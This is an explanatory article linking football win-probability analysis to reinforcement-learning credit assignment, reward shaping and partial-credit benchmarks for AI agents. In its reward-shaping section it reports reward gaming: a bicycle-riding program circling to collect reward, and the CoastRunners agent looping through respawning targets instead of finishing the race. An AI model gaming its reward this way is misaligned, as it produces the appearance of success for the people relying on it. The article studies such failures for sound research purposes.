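The f's are smooth curves fitted to past games, T is the number of seconds left in the game, h is the half, u marks the last two minutes of a half, and the t's are the timeouts the offense and defense have left. Dividing the expected lead, D, by T + 1 makes the same lead count for more as time runs out. An expected lead of 4 points gives 4/1,801, or 0.002, with half the game left, and 4/58, or 0.069, with 57 seconds left, which is about 30 times as much.

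*Win probability added* is win probability after a play minus win probability before it, so it is the same measure as value added. In the 2018 Super Bowl, Philadelphia scored a touchdown on fourth down from the 1-yard line with 38 seconds left in the first half. Yurko and colleagues valued the situation before the play at 2.78 expected points, so the touchdown added 4.22. It also added about 12.7 percentage points of win probability. Their win probability model doesn't account for team strength, so every game starts at 50%. When they tested it on seasons they hadn't used to fit it, its estimates were well calibrated in every quarter, but calibration over many plays doesn't guarantee that any one estimate is right.

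### A touchdown that lowered the chance of winning

In the 2012 Super Bowl, the New York Giants trailed the New England Patriots 17–15 with 1:04 to play. The Giants had the ball on second down, 6 yards from the goal line, and the Patriots had one timeout left. The Patriots' coach, Bill Belichick, told his defense to let the runner score, the Associated Press reported in *Belichick*. If the defense had stopped the run, the Giants could have let most of the time pass and then kicked a short field goal, which Belichick thought would succeed well over 90% of the time.

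The runner, Ahmad Bradshaw, found nobody in his way. His quarterback, Eli Manning, was yelling at him not to score. Bradshaw tried to stop at the goal line, lost his balance and fell backward into the end zone. The touchdown put the Giants ahead 21–17 but left the Patriots 57 seconds to score one themselves.

Harvard Sports Analysis Collective's *The Super Bowl, Bill Belichick, and Letting Your Opponent Score* cites estimates from Burke's website of the Giants' chance of winning. It was 94% before Bradshaw's touchdown and 85% after it, and it would have been 96% if he had knelt just short of the goal line. The touchdown therefore had a value added of −9 percentage points and was 11 points worse than kneeling. Giving up the touchdown raised the Patriots' chance of winning from 6% to 15%.

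Expected points instead favors the touchdown over stopping at the 1-yard line. In Romer's figures, a touchdown is worth 6.4 points after accounting for the kickoff that follows. A first down at the 1-yard line is worth 5.55, and the third down the Giants would have had there is worth less. By that measure Bradshaw was right to score, because expected points doesn't account for the fact that a field goal was enough to put the Giants ahead, or that a touchdown would give Tom Brady the ball with time left to score.

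The 11-point gap is probably too exact. The Harvard article also estimates that if the Giants had knelt, then knelt again or failed to score on third down, they could have let the clock run to 25 seconds and faced fourth down from the 2-yard line with a win probability of 0.92. A plan that leads to a position worth 0.92 can't be worth 0.96, so the estimates are inconsistent by a few points. Even with the lower figure, scoring was 7 points worse than running down the clock.

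The Giants' coach and quarterback defended the touchdown. In *Coughlin, Manning agree Bradshaw's late TD was right call*, Manning said that "if something flukey happens and we miss that field goal, you feel terrible." Coach Tom Coughlin said the touchdown had always been in the back of his mind, though he conceded that he would not have wanted to leave so much time on the clock. His offensive coordinator had said after the game that the plan was to run down the clock and kick.

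Manning is right that stopping short of the goal line didn't guarantee a win, but neither did scoring, so the better choice was the one with the smaller risk. If the Giants had kicked with almost no time left, they would have lost roughly as often as the kick missed. Burke estimated that they would lose 15% of the time after the touchdown, so scoring was better only if the kick would miss more than 15% of the time. Belichick put the chance of a miss well below 10%.

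Another Giants running back, Brandon Jacobs, made a better argument for the touchdown. He told the Associated Press that the Patriots relied on short passes and needed far more than 57 seconds, whereas Drew Brees or Aaron Rodgers would have had plenty of time. Burke's estimates came from similar situations in past games, so they don't describe this offense against this defense. If the Giants could have held the Patriots off 95 times in 100, scoring was fine. But Jacobs made the argument after the Patriots had failed, and Brady had led many such drives before.

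The Patriots reached midfield, and their last pass fell to the ground in the end zone. The league's website ran the headline *Bradshaw saved from goat label after Giants defense holds*, which fairly describes how people judge such plays. But the result is almost no evidence of whether the choice was right. A team with an 85% chance of winning usually wins, and it would usually have won with a 92% or 96% chance too.

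In 2020, Todd Gurley of the Atlanta Falcons made the same mistake and lost. Atlanta trailed Detroit 16–14 with 1:12 left and had first down at the 10-yard line. Detroit had no timeouts, so Atlanta could have used up nearly all the remaining time before kicking a field goal. According to the Falcons, the team had agreed that Gurley should go down at the 1-yard line, but he broke several tackles and his momentum carried him over the goal line. Detroit then drove 75 yards in the last 64 seconds for the winning touchdown. Gurley's error looks worse than Bradshaw's because Atlanta lost, and it may actually have been worse because Detroit had no timeouts.

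In 2009, Maurice Jones-Drew of Jacksonville deliberately stopped a yard short of the goal line against a New York Jets team that was trying to let him score. His quarterback knelt twice to run down the clock, and Jacksonville won with a 21-yard field goal.

### Rating players and judging decisions

Analysts still commonly rank quarterbacks and whole offenses by expected points added, as Brill and colleagues note. They do so mainly because a player doesn't choose when his chances come. A good throw in a tied game with a minute left can raise his team's win probability by 30 percentage points, while the same throw in a game that is already lost doesn't raise it at all. Expected points added gives both throws similar credit. A season's total of win probability added depends heavily on a few plays in close games, which makes it a noisy measure of skill.

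Expected points is also a much better measure than the traditional statistics. Over the 2019 and 2020 seasons, quarterback Gardner Minshew completed 62.9% of his passes and threw 37 touchdowns against 11 interceptions. Those numbers look good, but his team was often behind, and theScore reports that he ranked only 28th in the league in expected points added per play.

A coach deciding what to do next, by contrast, faces a fixed situation and needs a measure that includes the score and the clock, because the decision depends on them. Bradshaw's run shows how much the two uses can differ, since it earned him positive expected points even though nobody tried to tackle him.

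Not everyone divides the work this way. Yurko and colleagues prefer player ratings based on win probability because they are measured directly in wins. They found that ratings based on expected points tended to be higher, and suggest that some players may do well in situations that no longer matter. As a compromise, Baldwin and Carl's website lets users filter out plays from games that were effectively over.

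Researchers have started to grade AI models in a similar way. *SportD* (Cekinmez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading vision–language models, which take in images as well as text, on 478 moments from the 2022 soccer World Cup when a player had the ball and had to shoot or pass. Each model was shown the seconds before the decision and chose either a shot or a pass to a particular teammate. A possession-value model then estimated how much each available action would raise the team's chance of scoring. Comparing the alternatives at the same moment shows how often a model chose the best action and how much value it lost when it didn't.

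The best model picked the highest-valued action 31.4% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the professional players, and all three models lost significantly more value than the players. The models shot less often and chose passes that moved the ball forward less, erring toward caution as Romer's coaches did. They also matched the real player's choice more often than chance predicts even when that choice was poor, which suggests they were partly imitating familiar patterns of play.

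SportD measures plays by the chance of scoring, so it is closer to expected points than to win probability. A team that leads by a goal with five minutes left may be wise to make a safe backward pass, but that would count as a mistake in SportD. Such choices may explain some of the gap between the professionals' 38.9% and a perfect score.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

An agent's step has the same basic structure as a football play, so the lesson of Bradshaw's touchdown applies directly to agents. A measure that ignores the time remaining can rank a harmful step above a useful one.

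In football both teams use the same clock, whereas an agent has its budget to itself. Bradshaw's play took only 7 seconds, and the harm came from the 57 seconds it left the Patriots. An agent that has passed three tests with no steps left has the reverse problem, because it needed more steps. The football case therefore illustrates a gap between progress and success, but not the usual cause of that gap in agents.

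A football team also faces an opponent who can use visible progress as bait. Belichick gave up a touchdown on purpose because he expected it to lower the Giants' chances of winning. An ordinary codebase has no opponent planting easy tests to make an agent fail, so traps there come from the structure of the task. The comparison with football is closer for agents that negotiate, trade or defend computer networks.

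Football differs most from agent evaluation in its data. The NFL's rules change only a little each year, and the 2026 changes listed in the *Official Playing Rules of the National Football League* (2026) mostly concern kickoffs, so third and 7 at midfield means nearly the same thing in thousands of games. The meaning of "three of four tests pass" varies by task because it depends on what the fourth test requires. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 coding runs, but these covered 19 agents and 500 tasks, or about one run per agent on each task. New models also replace old ones within months, whereas football analysts can pool several seasons.

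Evaluators of agents can often save the files and the agent's record partway through a run, restart from that point many times and count how many attempts succeed. Football analysts have no way to replay the Giants' second down many times to compare the results when Bradshaw kneels and when he doesn't.

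## How does reinforcement learning divide credit for a result among the steps that led to it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by having it attempt a task many times, giving it a number called a *reward*, and adjusting its behavior to increase that reward. If the reward comes only at the end of a run, the training method has to work out which steps contributed to it. This problem is called *credit assignment*. Evaluators have the same problem, because a run can contain both good and bad steps whether it succeeds or fails.

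### Value, action value and advantage

A *policy*, π, is the agent's way of choosing actions. For a language model, it amounts to a probability for each possible next action. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average total reward the agent earns from there if it follows π. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the average total if the agent takes action a first, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

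A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is the share of runs that succeed, so V is the success probability from the earlier sections. Many training methods also multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1, once for each step before the reward arrives. This makes V somewhat lower than the success probability. The examples below use γ = 1, so the two are equal.

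In the four-tests example, the agent that tosses a coin between patching and searching has a 57.8% chance of success with 12 steps left. If it patches first, its chance is 43.8%, and if it searches first, 71.9%. Patching therefore has an advantage of −14.1 percentage points and searching one of +14.1. The agent makes each choice half the time, so the two average out to zero. The same is true of every policy, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy takes:

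Σ π(a | s)·A(s, a) = Σ π(a | s)·Q(s, a) − V(s) = 0

A progress score can rise at almost every step of almost every run, but a correct success probability can't rise on average. If an evaluator expects the probability to be higher after the next step, the current estimate should already be higher. So if estimates of success probability drift upward over many runs of the same agent, some of them are wrong.

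A step is poor when its advantage is negative, meaning the agent would have done better on average by choosing as it usually does. The advantage leaves out luck, unlike value added and its football counterpart, win probability added.

The agent that always patches first never searches, so its runs contain no evidence that searching would be better. Training methods address this by adding some randomness to the agent's choices.

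### Why the time left belongs in the state

Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state s as v(s, T − t), where T is the time limit and t is the time already used. A training method that leaves out the remaining time, T − t, treats situations that differ only in time left as the same.

When the always-searching agent's search fails, all four tests still fail, so without the step count its position looks the same with 12, 8 or 4 steps left. Its true chances of success at those points are 87.5%, 75% and 50%. Every run passes through the 12-step position, half reach the 8-step position and a quarter reach the 4-step position, so the average over all visits is 78.6%. An estimator without the step count would give that figure every time, which is 29 percentage points too high when the agent has only one search left.

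The time left can also change which action is best. Pardo and colleagues built a driving problem in which a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a crash that ends the run. If the car is one place from the exit with one turn left, it should overtake, because that is more likely to move it forward. With two turns left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved, which succeeds 50% + 50% × 80% = 90% of the time. Overtaking first succeeds 80% + 10% × 80% = 88% of the time, since the second turn helps only if the car has neither moved nor crashed.

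When the researchers included the remaining time in a program's input, it learned to adjust its risks in this way. Programs without that information could learn only a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each place in the queue, and the mix varied from one training run to the next.

### Bonuses for progress

An agent rewarded only for success has nothing to learn from until it succeeds. Designers often add bonuses for intermediate progress, called *reward shaping*, but these can teach the wrong behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides on reward shaping (2016), the program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

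A program playing a boat-racing game later did much the same. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well a player raced. The program instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, repeatedly crashing and catching fire. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

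Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The bonus for leaving s₀ is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The bonus for leaving s₁ arrives one step later, so it counts as γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]. The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state. Only the ends remain:

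total bonus = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

With γ = 1, an agent that rides a bicycle back to its starting point receives no net shaping reward for the trip. A coding agent likewise receives none for breaking a test and then repairing it, whereas a plain bonus for each repair would reward it every time.

The bonuses lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the ranking of actions and the best policy stay the same. Ng and his colleagues also proved that rescaling the reward is the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the task.

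The argument needs one more condition, which is important for agents with a budget. The total includes Φ(s_N), the potential of the state where the run stops, and the agent's actions affect which state that is. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that designers must therefore set the potential to zero wherever a run ends, including at a step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

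Suppose Φ is the share of the four tests that pass, and the agent makes three patches and then runs out of steps.

| Event | Share of tests passing | Bonus if Φ keeps its last value | Bonus if Φ is zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patch | 25% | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second patch | 50% | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Third patch | 75% | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Budget runs out | 75% | 0 | −0.75 |
| Total | | 0.75 | 0 |

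If Φ keeps its last value when the run ends, three patches earn 0.75 even though the run was bound to fail. This does no harm in the original example, because searching still earns more. But if each search works only 10% of the time, at least one of three searches succeeds 27.1% of the time. A success earns 1 for the result plus 1 in bonuses, so always searching earns 0.54 on average, while three patches always earn 0.75. Training would then favor the policy that always fails. If Φ is set to zero at the end, patching earns 0 and searching earns 0.271 on average, the same as without any bonus.

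The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a poor potential can still slow learning. The share of passing tests would be a poor potential here because it rewards each patch immediately and cancels that reward only at the end. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to a goal, and a potential based on the number of flags collected sped up learning. Unlike the patches, the flags were necessary steps toward the goal.

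Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be V under the best policy. With γ = 1, the bonus for each step would be its value added under that policy. No action could earn more than zero on average, and harmful actions would earn less, so the agent could immediately tell which actions to avoid. But a designer who already knew V would have little need to train the agent.

### Dividing the result after the run

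Another approach is to let the run finish and then divide the result among its steps. The crudest way is to give every step the same credit. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has an agent attempt the same task several times and scores each run by

(R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

where R is the run's reward. Every step in a run then gets that run's score. If two of eight runs succeed, each step in the successful runs gets +1.73 and each step in the others gets −0.58.

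A useless patch in a successful run therefore gets as much credit as the search that found the bug. Over many runs, searching gets more credit on average because the coin-tosser succeeds more often when it searches first. In any one group of eight, though, the runs that patch first may do better by chance. If all eight runs fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

*Return redistribution* instead gives each step its own share of the reward. In RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019), a network predicts the final reward after each step, based on the run so far. Each step's share is the change in that prediction. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after a patch, the patch gets −0.2, even if the run later succeeds.

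*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in the same year, works backwards from the result. It compares how often the agent takes an action in successful runs with how often it takes the action in all runs. The coin-tosser patches first in 50% of all its runs but in only 37.8% of those that succeed, a ratio of 0.76. It searches first in 62.2% of the runs that succeed, a ratio of 1.24. By Bayes' rule, these ratios equal Q/V:

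P(action a, given success) / P(action a) = P(success, given a) / P(success) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

For the patch, that is 43.8/57.8, again 0.76. The advantage is positive when this ratio is above 1 and negative when it is below 1, because hindsight credit divides the same two numbers that the advantage subtracts.

The most direct way to estimate Q is to stop after a step, let the agent continue from there many times, and calculate the share of continuations that succeed. The estimate is rough if there are few continuations.

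### Paying for a change in the chance of success

Researchers working on mathematics problems were the first to use such continuations widely with language models. They used them to set *process rewards*, which are rewards for single steps. At first, people labeled each step as correct or incorrect, but this was too expensive on a large scale. Later projects instead scored each step by the share of continuations that reached the right answer. According to Setlur and colleagues, that improved results by only 1 to 2% over rewarding the final answer alone.

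They argued that the rewards measured the wrong thing. Q, the share of continuations that succeed, is high for any step taken from a promising position, even a bad step. In one of their illustrations, a program that keeps only the partial solutions with the highest Q keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 5 percentage points and drops one that raised it by 20, because the worse step started from a better position. The advantage, Q − V, corrects for this by subtracting V, the chance of success before the step.

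In models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, using advantages to guide the search for solutions was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions by predicted correctness. Adding advantages to the training reward raised accuracy by more than 6% and cut the data needed to reach a given accuracy to between a fifth and a sixth.

Setlur and colleagues calculated these advantages for a different policy from the one they were training. They had shown that adding an agent's own advantages to the final reward leads to the same updates as using the final reward alone, because ordinary training already strengthens each action in proportion to its advantage.

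Several methods that estimate step credit from an agent's own runs have done much better than GRPO, even though that result seems to leave them little room for improvement. This is probably because the result concerns exact averages, whereas in practice there may be only eight runs of each task. With so few runs, a better estimate of each step's advantage reduces the noise, even if it would make no difference with unlimited runs.

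### Step credit for agents

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025) applied return redistribution to language-model agents in *SPA-RL*. They had an agent attempt each training task ten times and trained a second model, the progress estimator, to score every step so that the scores in a run added up to its final reward. During training, the agent earned each step's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the environment could carry out the action.

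In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent trained only on the final reward with PPO, a standard method, completed 73.9% of unseen tasks. SPA-RL raised this to 79.1%. Although the method is named for its progress scores, they account for only part of the gain. The agent completed 77.6% of tasks with the bonus for executable actions but no progress scores, and the same share with the scores but no bonus. The usual test set has 134 unseen tasks, so adding the scores to the bonus gained two tasks.

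Requiring the scores to add up to the final reward also doesn't determine how to divide it. An estimator could put the entire reward on the last step or spread it evenly and still meet that requirement. The division matters, since an even split did no better than PPO. SPA-RL completed 25% more tasks than PPO on runs of 25 to 29 steps but did worse on runs of under five steps, as expected if it helps mainly when the reward is far away.

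Hindsight credit has produced larger gains. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines eight runs of a task into one map, in which identical states share a point. It estimates the probability of success from each state using where the agent went next and how those runs ended. Each step's credit is log(V(s′)/V(s)), where V(s) and V(s′) are the estimates before and after the step. This credit is added to the GRPO score for the whole run. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 71.1% of ALFWorld tasks after training with GRPO and 95.7% with GraphHCA. In Sokoban, a slightly larger model that played from images improved from 71.1% with GRPO to 84.0% with GraphHCA.

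Zhu and colleagues compared their method with GraphGPO, which scores a step by how much it shortens the shortest route to the goal that any of the runs found. That is close to assuming the best possible continuation, and GraphGPO reached 91.0% on ALFWorld. Zhu and colleagues' method reached 95.7% when it valued each state by the average continuation in the data, but 90.1% when it used the best continuation instead. For training, at least, crediting a step by what this agent usually does next seems to work better.

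GraphHCA has the weakness that Pardo and colleagues warned about. In its formula, the chance of success depends only on the state, so it merges two runs that reach the same state even if one has 30 steps left and the other has 3. Zhu and colleagues multiply the estimate by 0.95 for each further step to the goal, which lowers it for states followed by detours but still doesn't account for how many steps a run has left. The method evidently works on ALFWorld despite this, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular run can still finish would need to include the number of steps left.

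Other recent work estimates how far to trust the credit for a single step. Whether the coin-tosser's first move is a patch or a search explains only about 8% of the variance in the result. The rest comes from later coin tosses and the luck of the searches. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate this kind of ratio for each state. They rely on step credit where the action explains much of the variation in results and shrink that credit toward zero where later events explain most of the variation.

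In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu and colleagues reward changes in predicted success, and they similarly give a prediction less weight when they estimate that it is less reliable. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the step with credit for the whole run, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's own response was. When every run in a group fails, GRPO has no differences in outcome to learn from, so *TRCA* (2026) makes step rewards the main signal.

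### What training on whole runs improves

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training that rewards success makes an agent choose better steps. They put a 4-billion-parameter model and a GRPO-trained version of it in identical situations, half taken from each version's runs. In every situation, they sampled 16 actions from each version and compared the actions' average quality.

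The experiments used two tasks, FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT. In FrozenLake, a player must cross an icy grid without falling into a hole. The grid is simple enough to calculate the exact Q-value of each action over the remaining turns, assuming the best possible play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming task, each step's score was the share of unit tests that its code passed.

Training had mostly taught the model to recover from errors. The trained version chose better actions than the original model in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT ones, and its average quality was no higher. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better actions in 65.7% and 67.3% of situations, respectively. It also finished more often from there, 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT.

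The FrozenLake result is stronger evidence for this than the DeepCoder-MT result. The step score on DeepCoder-MT is the share of tests that pass, so code that an agent runs to learn about a bug may score badly and still be a good step. During training, this score fell by 0.097 while the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, and some of the fall may have been useful exploration. The exact Q on FrozenLake doesn't have this problem, although it assumes perfect play afterwards, which neither version would manage.

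Credit assignment is a plausible explanation. GRPO gives a mistake and its repair the same positive score if the run succeeds, and a mistake does little to lower the chance of success when the agent has many steps. In the four-tests example, the first patch lowers the always-searching agent's chance of success by 12.5 percentage points when it has 12 steps. With 40 steps, the patch would lower it by only 0.1 points, from 99.9% to 99.8%, so even a method that measured advantage perfectly would barely penalize it. An agent trained with 40 steps may therefore keep patching when it has only 12.

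The models did depend on the budget in this way. The table gives the share of DeepCoder-MT tasks that at least one of eight runs solved, at different fractions of the full 10-turn budget. BudgetMix, the researchers' own method, gives the agent a random budget for each task during training and tells it how many turns are left.

| Model | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
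| GRPO, full budget | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 38.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |

The GRPO-trained model beat the original by almost 11 points when allowed all its turns, but did about 5 points worse when allowed only a quarter of them. An evaluator who tested only the full budget would have recommended the trained model for a job with fewer turns, on which the original was better.

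On FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate each action's exact Q, rewarding actions by that value kept performance steadier across budgets, particularly tight ones. GiGPO, which compares the different actions an agent took from the same state, also kept performance steadier. On a tool-use benchmark, where nobody can calculate the exact Q, GiGPO did little better than GRPO under tight budgets. BudgetMix, which needs no scores for individual steps, improved results there too. When agents trained with GRPO had a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix raised the share of tool-use tasks they solved from 2.5% to 8.5%.

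## What do benchmarks that give partial credit measure, and what do they miss?

A benchmark that records only success or failure gives little information about tasks that almost every agent fails. Ten of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench completed no task perfectly, so all ten would tie for last in a ranking by perfect completions. Of the 782 runs, 50 scored at least 0.95 out of 1, which the researchers count as a pass. Another 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 fell in between. Pass-or-fail scoring would count those 491 runs the same as runs that achieved nothing.

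Partial credit distinguishes near misses from other failed runs. The model Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five near misses, the best scoring 0.94. Subtask scores can also help locate a failure, because an agent that fails only the last of several checks has a different problem from one that fails them all.

There were 90 near misses, with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95. Li and colleagues take them as a sign that many runs get very close to solving the task. Many of them may, but the agent with three patches and three steps left would also count as a near miss, at exactly 0.75, even though it has no chance of finishing.

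### Computing partial credit

Ma, Zhang and colleagues introduced an early progress score for language-model agents in 2024. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, covered nine kinds of task, from household chores to spreadsheets, and split many of them into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave, and each subgoal is worth a quarter. For tasks such as spreadsheets, they instead measured how closely the current state matched the goal. The progress rate after step t is the highest score so far:

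r_t = max f(s_i, g), over all steps i from 0 to t

Here f(s_i, g) is how well the state after step i matches the goal g. GPT-4, the best model tested, averaged 70.0% progress and completed 47.9% of tasks. The measure also separated weak models that rarely succeeded. Llama2-13b completed 2.1% of tasks with a progress rate of 18.9%, and Mistral-7b completed 3.9% with a progress rate of 24.6%.

Because the formula takes the highest score so far, an agent that undoes its own progress keeps the credit. AgentBoard includes Blocksworld, the type of block-stacking puzzle in which the Sussman anomaly occurs. If f is the share of goal conditions that hold, an agent that starts the Sussman anomaly by putting B on C gets 50%, and it keeps that score when it takes B off again to free A.

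Ma and colleagues checked their measure against human judgment. Four of them rated the progress of 60 runs for each of eight kinds of task without seeing the automatic scores, and their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with those scores for every kind of task. This is good evidence that the measure matches what people mean by progress. But the raters estimated how much of the task was done, not how likely the agent was to finish.

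Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench scores the files and results that exist when the run ends:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Each subtask k has a score r_k, from 0 to 1, and a weight w_k. The weights are equal by default, but the designers can give the final goal a larger one. An agent loses credit for work that it later destroys. Most of the reward depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, so an agent that fixes only the visible examples earns little.

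*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., October 2026) extended the benchmark to 77 tasks, raised the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours and graded each run every 30 minutes. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and must write one that behaves the same way on hidden cases. Runs on these tasks averaged 0.221 when graded pass or fail and 0.653 with partial credit.

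In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) test agents on professional jobs such as programming a machine tool or building a financial workbook. For most tasks, they use a method they call gate-and-score, which gives partial credit only to work that passes a yes-or-no check, for example that the cutting tool won't collide with anything. Work that fails the check scores 0, whatever else is right. If the work passes, the grader scores its quality, such as how closely the finished surface matches the design.

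A gate gives credit only to work that meets a minimum standard, so its effect depends on what it checks. In the four-tests example, three patches would keep their 0.75 if the gate required the program to run, but would drop to 0 if it required the fourth test to pass.

The table gives results for the agent with the highest full-success rate in each study. For Agents' Last Exam, that is OpenAI's Codex harness running GPT-5.5, based on all three difficulty tiers combined.

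| Benchmark | Agent | Full success | Mean score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard | GPT-4 | 47.9% | 70.0% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Grok 4.5 | 19.6% | 51% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-6-Astra | 42.9% | 69% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tier | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam, middle tier | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

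The gap is similar on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop-computer tasks. Snorkel AI's *Milestone-Based Evaluation and Training for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) reports best results of 20.6% for full success and 54.8% with partial credit.

Pass rate and mean score usually rank agents similarly, but not always. Their rank correlation was 0.74 across the 17 models in the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. In Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues compared Codex with ALE-Claw, a simpler harness they built around the same model. In the easiest tier, Codex fully solved more tasks (38.1% against 32.8%), but ALE-Claw had the higher mean score (67.4% against 64.7%). That tier has only 67 tasks, so both differences could be noise.

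In AgentBoard, CodeLlama-34b made more progress than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but succeeded less often (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" action in tool-use tasks. They consider the progress rate's lower sensitivity to such quirks a strength. That is reasonable for comparing what the models are able to do, but for someone who needs the job done, an agent that never finishes has failed, and the progress rate does not show that failure.

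### Progress per turn

None of these scores includes how quickly the agent worked. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, add speed for agents that talk with a simulated user. In their framework, TED, a *judge* (a model that scores an agent's steps or results) decides which subgoals the agent has achieved. If the agent's final progress is p(T) and it took T conversational turns to get there, then

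progress per turn = p(T) / T

This is the average gain per turn. The intermediate values cancel when the gains are added up, as they did for potential-based bonuses, so the order in which the agent completes the subgoals doesn't affect the result. For tasks where early progress matters, Chong and colleagues instead plot progress against turns and measure the area under the curve, which is larger when the agent completes subgoals sooner. They assume that an agent can't undo a milestone.

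In one of the tasks, a search for a reminder, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 both made 0.20 progress per turn, but their areas were 0.88 and 0.61 respectively. Mistral Nemo used its tools immediately and asked for clarification afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first. Both reached the same final progress, so asking first did not improve GPT-5's result here. But asking early would lower the area even if the answer prevented a serious mistake.

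Like the other progress scores, progress per turn takes no account of the turns that remain.

### Fast starts and long plateaus

Agents often end up with partial credit because they run out of budget. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) examined such runs by hand in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. GPT-5.5 attempted 165 tasks on test versions of websites such as shops and forums. It had up to 25 actions per task, a running record of its progress and, for most tasks, written guidance. The reviewers counted 63 successes, 12 of which the automatic grader had wrongly rejected.

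Of the 102 failed runs, 40 used up all their actions and left enough evidence to analyze. The reviewers divided each task into subgoals and counted a subgoal only when the recorded pages showed that the agent had achieved it. These 40 runs peaked at 56.2% verified progress on average. Eight reached at least 80%, but none reached 100%, so none had completed the task and then spoiled it.

Progress came fastest at the start. The first two actions added 23.6 and 19.0 percentage points on average, and the next four added 9.9, 8.6, 7.4 and 4.2. The agent recorded these increments itself, and the reviewers didn't verify them. Its records gave usable figures for only 91 of the 165 tasks. AgentBoard had found a similar pattern two years earlier on web and tool-use tasks, where even strong models peaked early and then stagnated.

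Gan and colleagues suggest that when an agent's progress plateaus after a fast start, someone monitoring it should check whether the task is complete or change strategy, instead of letting the agent use the rest of its budget. Allowing 25 actions instead of 15 raised the number of successes only from 61 to 63 with the written guidance, and lowered it from 58 to 57 without it. The researchers caution that the two budgets aren't directly comparable, and they ran each task only once per setting.

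This audit shows that agents can make progress and still fail, but not that progress lowers their chance of success. Opening the right page early was probably necessary. The largest group of failures, 32 of the 102, came from scrolling up and down without finding anything new, which completes no milestone. In each failed run, the reviewers also marked the earliest error that materially reduced the chance of finishing within the remaining budget, which is in effect a human judgment of value added. They report what kinds of errors these were, but not how many also completed a subgoal. That count would show how often real agents do what the patching agent does.

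Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better evidence about how the chance of success changes over a run. Of 1,143 runs, 189 reached a score of 0.95 within three hours, or 16.5%. According to Li and colleagues, 58% of these solutions came in the first hour and 21% in each of the next two. The chance of success for runs that were still unsolved can be calculated from those shares:

| Time used | Runs still unsolved | Solved later | Share solved later |
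|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1,143 | 189 | 16.5% |
| 1 hour | about 1,033 | about 79 | 7.7% |
| 2 hours | about 994 | about 40 | 4.0% |

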